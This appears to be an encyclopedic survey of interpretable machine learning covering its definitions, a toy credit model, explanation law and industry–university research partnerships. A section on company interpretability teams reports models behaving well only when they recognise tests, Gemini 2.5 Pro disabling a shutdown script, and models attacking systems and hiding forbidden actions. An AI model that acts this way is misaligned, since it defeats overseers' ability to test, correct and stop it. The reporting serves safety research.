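# Interpretable machine learning as a joint research goal of companies and universities

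## What interpretability means and how it became a research programme

Interpretable machine learning is a field of computer science and statistics concerned with making learned models and their decisions understandable to people. In a typical case, a bank refuses a loan because its software predicts that the risk is too high, and the applicant asks why. The bank also wants an answer, because its staff must defend the refusal and want to know whether the software was wrong. Companies hold most of the models and records in such cases, universities have supplied many of the methods for explaining them, and much of the work is now joint.

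### Why the designers may not know

The software in this case is a trained model, which is a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. Each fact it uses is a feature, for example the number of late payments. The formula also contains adjustable numbers, its weights, and no one at the bank chooses these by hand. The developers gather records of past loans, along with what happened to each, and pick a general form for the formula. They then run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the predictions match the records as closely as possible. For a formula f with weights θ, features z, a known outcome y and a measure of error ℒ, training searches for

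$$\arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(f(z;\theta),\, y)$$

over all the past records. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, point out that this expression says little about how easy the finished formula will be for anyone to understand. Low error is all it asks for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put the designers' position in one line: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

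With three or four weights this hardly matters, since anyone, including the developers, can read the result. A deep neural network, however, passes its inputs through many layers of simple units and can have billions of weights. An engineer could print every weight and still not know why the loan was refused. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor may not know either, because the vendor may keep the formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps proprietary.

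### Competing definitions

Researchers agree that the applicant should get some kind of answer, but they disagree about what would count as one, starting with what the word "interpretability" means.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a widely quoted definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Most of the wording comes from a dictionary entry for "interpret", but Doshi-Velez and Kim added "to a human". Those words matter most because they make understandability a fact about people, which researchers have to establish by experiment. On this view, the strongest evidence comes from giving the explanation to the people who will use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measuring whether they do the job better. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that earlier work relied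 on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models interpretable, such as those that use few features, and then look for the best model in that class. That gave no way to decide whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one that reasons from a few typical examples.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, start from what a scientist or analyst wants to learn. They define the field as the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". The object of interest here is the world that the data describe, for example who defaults and under what circumstances, and the model is an instrument for finding out. An interpretation succeeds on three counts:

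- **Predictive accuracy:** the model fits the data well. If it does not, whatever anyone reads out of it is suspect.
- **Descriptive accuracy:** the interpretation correctly captures what the model has learned.
- **Relevancy:** the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem it has chosen. A doctor with one patient to diagnose wants different information from an engineer who is checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

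For Rudin, interpretability belongs to the model. An interpretable model is one whose form its builders have constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as a change to the training problem. Instead of minimising error alone, the developers look for the model f that minimises

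$$E(f) + C \cdot P(f)$$

subject to an interpretability constraint on f. Here E(f) is the model's average error over the past records, and P(f) is a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to interpret. In the loan case the penalty might count the features that the model uses, and the constraint might demand that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise. The constant C sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a simpler model. Rudin and colleagues stress that the right constraints differ from domain to domain. Few features may suit a table of financial records, but nobody would find an image classifier easier to understand because it looked at only a few pixels.

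The same piece of work can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose the bank keeps a black box and adds a second program that prints a reason with every refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim would count the project a success if loan officers who see the reasons catch more mistakes. Murdoch and colleagues would ask whether the reasons match what the black box learned and whether they teach the bank something about default. By Rudin's definition, the bank still has no interpretable model, even if the reasons are helpful. If the bank instead replaces the black box with five short rules, it satisfies Rudin's constraint. But the rules fail the first of Murdoch and colleagues' conditions if they predict badly, and they fail Doshi-Velez and Kim's test with people if the officers cannot work with them.

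Some authors handle the conflict by giving "interpretable" and "explainable" different meanings. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) follow Rudin in using "interpretable" for models that people can read and "explainable" for black boxes with explanations attached. They connect this distinction to two questions from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton: "How does the model work?" and "What else can the model tell me?" They also concede that many authors treat the words as synonyms, which remains more common.

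Researchers still disagree about what interpretability means. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, found no consensus definition and adopted a very broad one, which covers human-understandable insights into the data, the model or its output. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives a nearly opposite definition, which ties interpretability to a model's structure and inner workings and makes it independent of the data and of domain knowledge. Rudin, by contrast, had called interpretability domain-specific. The physics paper also counts some practical matters towards a full understanding of a model, including whether outsiders can query it, whether its owner has released the code and whether anyone could retrain it. These would matter to a university group that depends on a company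 for access.

Without a definition of interpretability, two teams can each report that their method explains a model better and have no shared way to settle the disagreement. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare this situation with ordinary prediction, where a developer measures a model's accuracy by running it on cases with known outcomes and counting the errors. Explanations have no known correct answers to check against.

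Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), researchers at IBM and several European universities, try to fix this in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They object that existing definitions, including that of Doshi-Velez and Kim, provide neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing it in. Their first condition makes precise the idea that a user can predict the model. Suppose a model processes a loan application and someone translates its output into the user's terms. The condition is met if, for every possible application, the user would reach the same result by starting with a translated application and predicting the output from their own mental picture of the model.

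The condition is necessary but too weak, and it is impractical to check by brute force. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly 10³⁰, and each would need its own comparison. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add three further conditions. The model should discard information that is irrelevant to the task, its concepts should have the meanings the user gives them, and it should have a form that the user can reason about.

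This looks like real progress on precision. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, released by much the same team in June 2026, five months after the first paper, uses three conditions instead of four. But Barbiero and colleagues write that the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable remain "an open question". They make every answer relative to a stated user, so different assumptions about the user yield different theories, much as different postulates yield different geometries. If they are right, a bank and a university that want to work together have to state who must understand the model, and well enough to do what, because there is no single definition they can look up.

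### Distinctions that the field does share

Researchers who differ over the definition still use much the same set of contrasts to describe their methods.

An interpretable model is one that people can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features. A post hoc explanation applies a separate method to a trained model without changing it. Often that method is a second, simpler model that copies most of the original model's behaviour. In Rudin's lending example, the simpler model predicts that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

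Molnar and colleagues note that linear models with hundreds of features and decision trees with many levels are hard for anyone to follow, even though both types of model are generally considered readable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives some words in a text more weight than others. Several researchers had thought these weights showed how a network reasoned, until a series of papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether they did.

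Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a particular loan application was rejected, an example Doshi-Velez and Kim use. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. They suggest that global explanations matter more for scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local ones when someone needs a justification for a specific decision. The two are easy to confuse, but a factor that decided one application, such as late payments, may not be the one that matters most across all the bank's customers, and a sound summary of the model's behaviour across those customers may explain little about a single applicant.

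The contrast between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble in practice. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a text generator that learns to imitate explanations written by humans. Its training makes the text read well, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's calculation. They consider that such an explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The same worry applies to a credit officer who stops looking once the stated reason sounds sensible.

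An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the original could reproduce most of its predictions by using race, even though the original model does not use race.

Language models have made these questions more pressing because they produce fluent reasons for almost anything. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

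### From printed rules to the inside of networks

Interpretable models are much older than the field's name. Molnar and colleagues trace them to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century. Software that could display an explanation of its output on request came later, with the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules that human specialists supplied.

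The best documented of these is MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford to advise physicians on infections. One of its rules states that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is Neisseria. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that an English version would help physicians too.

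By late 1976 the feature had become quite refined. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, the program prints its current goal, the facts it has already established and the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of goals, and HOW followed by a number shows where a fact came from, which in one instance was the user's own earlier answer. The developers had guessed that physicians would insist on a feature like this. In a survey almost ten years after the idea first took hold, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable system.

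MYCIN's traces showed the rule the program was actually using, so its explanations were faithful more or less by construction. Later methods would struggle to match this. However, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that such systems could display a rule but did not represent why it was correct. The project's members came to the same view and found the gap especially severe in teaching, because students could not be expected to know the medicine behind the rules.

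Later methods that learned from data, such as neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), often predicted well, but no specialist had written their rules, and they produced no plain-language trace of their reasoning. Interest in explaining them grew slowly at first. Judging by web searches and published papers, Molnar and colleagues date the take-off to around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest. Two popular ways of scoring the features behind a single prediction followed, LIME in 2016 and a method based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, in 2017. In May 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI, which Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications related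 to interpretability in the five years before their paper. By 2020, start-ups were specialising in the subject and large technology companies were offering software for it.

Most of those methods study how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, but another line of work examines what happens inside the model. Barez and colleagues trace its precursors to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to represent concepts across many units at once. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line.

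From 2020, the "Circuits" research programme of Chris Olah and colleagues gave this scattered work the common aim of describing a network as internal features joined by understandable algorithms. The work gradually became known as mechanistic interpretability. By mid-2024, researchers had used a tool called the sparse autoencoder to search for such features in models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies such as Anthropic, describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

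### A toy credit model

The methods that have come out of this history are easier to compare on a model small enough to see whole. The invented model used from here on takes two yes-or-no features, late payments (L) and high card use (U), and predicts the chance that a borrower will default. The bank refuses any loan with a predicted risk above 20%.

| Late payments (L) | High card use (U) | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
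|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | Grant |
| Yes | No | 15% | Grant |
| No | Yes | 10% | Grant |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | Refuse |

The refused applicant therefore has both late payments and high card use. These four rows are the entire model, so anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against what the model computes.

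## Deciding what must be explained, to whom and why

The four rows of the toy credit model contain all the information about the refusal, but the applicant, the bank's auditors and its engineers would each want something different from them. A team that aims to "make the model explainable" has not decided which of these people the explanation is for, so no result could show that the team had failed.

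The goal becomes testable once the team writes down who will receive the explanation, what decision that person faces, what question they are asking, and what result would count as success. That result has to be one the team could fail to reach, such as people doing measurably better with the explanation than without it.

### Six roles around one model

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) offers a checklist of six roles for identifying who an explanation is for. Creators build or own the system. Operators feed it inputs and read its outputs, as customer-facing staff do in a bank. Executors make the decision. The paper classes senior bank employees as executors because they set the rule, while the staff at the counter only pass on the result. The loan applicant is the decision-subject, and past borrowers whose records trained the model are data-subjects. Examiners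 audit or investigate the system, as a financial regulator might. One person can hold several roles.

The checklist helps a team notice people and facts it could easily miss. In the toy example, the model produced a risk of 40%, but someone senior chose to refuse every loan above 20%. Explaining only the 40% leaves out half of the reason for the refusal. Data-subjects also have questions, though they may not know that the bank used their records. If the bank deletes a record at a data-subject's request, a neural network will behave as before until someone retrains it, whereas a model that looks up the most similar past cases changes at once.

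People can disagree about how to assign the roles. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when software recommends a treatment. The doctor is responsible for the advice, but the patient usually makes the final decision.

People in different roles can also want incompatible things. The applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. For example, the applicant could pay off a credit card the week before reapplying and run the debt up again afterwards. The toy model would then grant the loan, although the chance of default may not have changed. A team has to decide how much to reveal before it chooses a method, because the lender may refuse to release one that serves the applicant perfectly.

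### Three goals worked through

The applicant usually wants to know what would have led to a different answer. In the toy model, the risk falls to 10% without the late payments and to 15% without the high card use, and either change would be enough. The applicant can reduce card use within weeks, while late payments stay on the record. A good explanation for this person would therefore mention card use first, even though late payments alone raise the risk more than high card use alone.

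A model validator is an employee who checks a model before the bank relies on it and who did not build it. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, this role is closest to an examiner. The validator wants to know whether the model relies on anything that the past records do not support. In the toy model, the suspicious part is the extra 20 percentage points it adds when late payments and high card use occur together. Without them, the applicant's risk would be 20%, made up of a starting risk of 5%, 10 points for late payments and 5 for high card use. The bank would then grant the loan, since it refuses only above 20%. The validator can count in the records how many borrowers had both problems and how many of them defaulted. If only a dozen had both, the model's 40% estimate is little better than a guess.

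The developer starts from the model's errors. For example, borrowers with both problems may be repaying more often than the model predicts, and the developer must decide whether to correct the records, collect more of them or change the form of the model.

| Person | Decision | Question | Result that would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Whether to contest the refusal or change something and reapply | What would have got me the loan? | More applicants can name a change that really would reverse the decision than with the bank's present letter |
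| Model validator | Whether to approve the model | Does it rely on anything the records do not support? | Validators find more deliberately planted faults than with accuracy figures alone, and reject no more sound models |
| Developer | What to repair | Why is it wrong in these cases? | Repairs chosen with the explanation cut errors on new cases by more than repairs chosen without it |

The bank can rarely run such tests on the people and situations it cares about, so it may have to recruit volunteers who imagine that a bank has refused them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes how to choose such a stand-in. The team calls the real aim a North Star and the stand-in a proxy task. It judges a proxy by whether success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the aim.

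A proxy can also become misleading once people optimize for it. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The bank could make the same mistake by rewording its letter until volunteers pass a quiz, even though real applicants, who are anxious and in a hurry, still do not know what to do.

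The team adds some working rules that would also suit a bank. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and build new ones only when those have failed. They should also set a time limit on open-ended exploration (the team aims for two weeks) and end it with a prediction that an experiment can test.

### Whether people want the explanation at all

Much of the advice on who needs which explanation is guesswork. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed proposals that match groups of people to kinds of explanation, such as evidence of fair decisions for regulators and grounds for trust for users. They found few attempts to check these proposals with the people concerned. IBM already matches explanations to people in a product demonstration, which shows the same loan case on separate screens for a customer, a loan officer and a data scientist.

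Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals with direct experience of AI or autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average. They asked how someone had explained the systems to them, what they felt they needed to know to do their jobs properly, and when more knowledge would have helped. They used the answers to compile a "Playbook" of what people in different roles want from explanations, with related difficulties and cautions.

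Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations, or even that they needed better ones than they had. A standard explanation method would not meet many of the needs they described. They wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted, and they wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some had to explain the system to somebody else, which takes more than being satisfied with an explanation themselves.

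The interviews are also evidence against designing one explanation per group. All but two of the participants had experience in more than one role, and people in the same group could have quite different responsibilities. This is a reason to define the goal by a decision and a question, because "loan officers" may include one person who talks to applicants and another who trains new staff.

Eighteen interviews are too few to estimate the proportion precisely, and the sample was narrow. Sixteen of the interviewees were men, and all were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. Nor can a bank learn from these interviews how many refused applicants want reasons. The finding is still a good reason to ask a few intended recipients what they want before building anything, and to accept that they may ask for the engineer's telephone number. The bank has less freedom with applicants, however,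 because the law determines part of what it must give them.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the specific reasons or state that the applicant has a right to them, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the passage quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a forum for bank staff.

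The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, officially interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that they include every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

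In effect, this legally requires explanations to be faithful. A bank that took its reasons from a simpler copy of its model could, as in Rudin's rearrest example, give reasons that played no part in the decision.

The duty is much weaker on the applicant's own question, since a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The toy bank could comply by writing "late payments; card use", without mentioning that lower card use alone would have secured the loan.

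Choosing which reasons to give can also be difficult. The CFPB accepts comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or for all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. The comparison is easy with a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. The toy model doesn't, because half of the 40% risk arises only when the two factors occur together, so someone must decide how to divide that half between them.

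The 2026 changes to Regulation B apparently do not affect notices of reasons. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes, and removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers the same three topics and does not mention notices of reasons.

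A 2023 CFPB circular, reproduced by Compliance Alliance, stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, even if those reasons may surprise consumers. Circulars are guidance, and the CFPB withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025. Whether or not it withdrew this one, the regulation and its official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the applicant's question more directly. When a company makes a significant decision about someone purely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

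The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For the toy applicant, it would be "with low card use, the bank would have granted the loan."

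A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would affect both automated decisions and access requests, so a project that relies on these rules needs to check the text in force when it starts.

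The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives the person affected the right to have the bank explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the decision and what the main elements of that decision were.

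Article 13 does not apply yet. It is one of several rules that were due to take effect for credit scoring in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, gives the new date for systems of this type as 2 December 2027, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring as one of these systems.

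It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It is not among the postponed provisions, and under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, everything without a special date has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. An applicant could try to rely on it now, though the bank would have a serious argument that it covers no systems until December 2027. A European bank planning a new model would be sensible to prepare for both articles, since the model will probably still be in use by then.

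### What companies and universities each want

Companies do this work partly to meet legal duties, but for many that is not the main reason. Developers want explanations because they help to find faults, and Tomsett and colleagues describe creators' interest almost entirely in terms of improving the system. Sales staff want customers to feel comfortable enough to keep using the product. A pharmaceutical company may care most about what a model has learned about a disease that its own scientists have not. Companies that build large language models also want explanations because they cannot be sure what those models will do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes finding out what models are thinking as "a task of overriding importance".

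Universities join the same projects for different reasons. They want unsolved problems to work on, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects such problems into a research agenda. Its contributors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the non-profit Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University and other universities, so companies and universities evidently agree on much of what needs solving. University groups also want money for students and computing, and real data, such as loan records that no public dataset can match. They can check a company's claims with less stake in the result, at least when the company is not paying for the check.

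The aims of companies and universities conflict in several places, most obviously over secrecy. A company may want its faults found and repaired quietly, whereas an academic who finds one wants to publish it. Access is also uneven. The DeepMind team attributes part of the success of a group at Anthropic to being among the first to look inside new models and to having private training records to study. Outsiders can do neither, although the team notes that simple methods suit outsiders well because these methods need less computing.

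Novelty is another source of friction. The DeepMind team admits that researchers, itself included, are strongly biased towards "fancy" techniques. A company is happy when an old method solves the problem, but a doctoral student may struggle to publish the result. Timetables also differ, since a company may drop a line of work after two weeks and a doctorate takes years.

The change to Regulation B could produce a sharper conflict. It removed the effects test, so an American bank has less legal reason under that regulation to ask whether its model refuses some groups more often than others. A university partner might consider this the most important question about the model. If the research goal names only the bank's validator and the bank's question, nobody on the project will be responsible for comparing refusal rates between groups.

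### Two company teams change their goals

Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have pursued a much larger goal than any in the table above. They hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out from the trained weights what computations a network performs and how these produce its behaviour. Both teams now prioritise more immediate work, for partly different reasons.

The DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025, calling the new approach "pragmatic". Its overall aim is for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to turn out well, and it now picks problems by how directly they bear on that aim. The team changed its approach partly out of disappointment, because complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.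 It also saw an opportunity, because newer models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a small number of active features. The team spent much of 2024 on them. It measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much that mattered.

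The team learned more from experiments with a definite task. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about a person. The team still cut back its work on them because the benefits did not justify the effort the field was putting in.

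Its favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In the company's standard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They only partly understood what was going on inside the model. Nanda (2025), a leading member of the DeepMind team, uses the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to tasks of this kind.

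In a second example, researchers could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of math problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

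*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that Anthropic's team shifted substantially over the previous year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

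Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment. Models, including Anthropic's own, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Meanwhile, reading a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

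This weakens one part of the DeepMind team's advice. Reading the model's written reasoning was the easy first step that solved the shutdown case, but it works only as long as that reasoning includes what matters. It still makes sense to start with simple methods, but fewer of them may be good enough in future, and techniques that inspect a model's internal activity become more valuable.

The two teams also differ on how much a task should direct their work. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and prefers to explore an odd behaviour until it makes sense. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. The DeepMind team accepts that this approach has worked unusually well for Lindsey's group, but doubts that most researchers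 have the same access and judgement.

The older aim of full understanding still has defenders. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the case that Anthropic researchers made for it in 2021. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would reveal unnoticed safety problems, perhaps even in models that did not exist yet. A proxy task cannot easily do this, because if the bank's validators find every planted fault, that shows only that they can find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

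Some readers of DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the planning itself. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can reduce risk substantially. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, that a team trying both to understand a model and to improve a score in practice ends up prioritizing the score.

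The history of science supports both sides. The DeepMind team has the stronger argument on one point: a claim to understand something should lead to predictions that could prove wrong. The team does not say that ambitious work should stop, and it describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Experience with sparse autoencoders is a fair reason to ask for such predictions early, but it is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because it mostly concerns one family of tools.

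In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had chosen those tools because of a mistake. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that nobody could read the neurons without first untangling the concepts. Cammarata now thinks that most neurons are understandable as they stand, even in models with trillions of weights. In an early image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons had seemed readable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

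If this is right, full understanding is a more realistic goal than either team's change of direction suggests. Large companies are paying attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and being able to read individual neurons is still some way from explaining how millions of them work together. The idea is also hard for outsiders to test on the most important models, and testingthewaters remarks that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs those laboratories keep private.

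## Organising the work between a company and a university

Researchers outside a company can study its private models only on terms the company accepts, and they often also need its money or computers. The form of the partnership therefore affects which questions they ask and which answers they can publish. Some partnerships last for years and cover many projects, while others centre on a single task. For example, the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to explain loan decisions, and the non-profit FinRegLab worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools for credit models.

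### A government programme

DARPA funded its explainable AI programme, which ran until 2021, and chose its audience of people who depend on a system's decisions or advice. For example, an intelligence analyst might receive a recommendation to investigate some activity and need to know why the system recommended it.

Universities such as Berkeley and Rutgers led some of the eleven teams that developed the methods, and companies such as Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics led others. DARPA expected three approaches: building models that people could read, getting explanations out of deep networks, and fitting a simpler model to a black box. A twelfth team worked on the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory was a separate evaluator.

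Under the plan, the developers would spend 18 months demonstrating their methods on problems of their own choosing. They would then spend 30 months on one of two common problems set by the evaluator, one in data analysis and the other in autonomous systems. Partway through the programme, Gunning and Aha reported that the teams were measuring whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance.

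DARPA dropped the common problems from this plan because the managers decided they would learn more from a wide variety of tasks. As a result, nobody could rank the eleven teams' methods, since each team had its own task and participants. DARPA also dropped the requirement that the psychology team turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the programme's results, which proved too ambitious. The team did produce a long literature review and some descriptive models, which helped the other teams design their experiments.

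The evaluator's job also changed. The developers ran their own user studies, and the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each study, including the choice of task, participants, hypothesis and measurements. This was a useful check on method, but a weaker one than having an outsider run the studies.

About 12,700 people took part in these studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked alone, many of them on paid crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large samples make small effects easier to detect, but a crowd worker who earns a few dollars for an online task has much less at stake than an intelligence analyst.

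The managers concluded that studies with users remain the best test of an explanation but are hard to design well. The most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in experimental psychology or in how people use computers. The managers found no kind of explanation that suited everyone, and thought the field still needed measures of effectiveness that developers could apply easily.

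DARPA's programme managers had expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. They revised this assumption when some systems performed better after being trained to produce explanations, perhaps because the explanations gave the systems more to learn from. The managers did not claim that this would always happen. They were judging their own programme, but they were open about what had failed, which makes their account more credible.

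A bank and a university could copy the mix of skills in DARPA's programme without its budget. The programme's most useful feature would be harder to reproduce, because DARPA could pay for psychologists and an evaluator that a single company, wanting a working product, might have left out.

### A joint laboratory

IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2017. IBM committed $240 million over ten years, according to BusinessLIVE's *IBM to explore artificial intelligence in partnership worth over $200m with MIT* (2017). The partners would jointly own the intellectual property from their projects, and IBM had an option to buy out MIT's share. John Kelly, then IBM's head of research, said he would watch whether breakthroughs reached the company's products and led to "higher prices, margin or share".

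Kelly expected MIT to benefit mainly from IBM's data. In interviews that MIT published in 2026, faculty members talked more about computing power and getting started than about data. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models, said the first project "let me launch my lab and start recruiting students". The project came just as research on language models began to need far more computing power.

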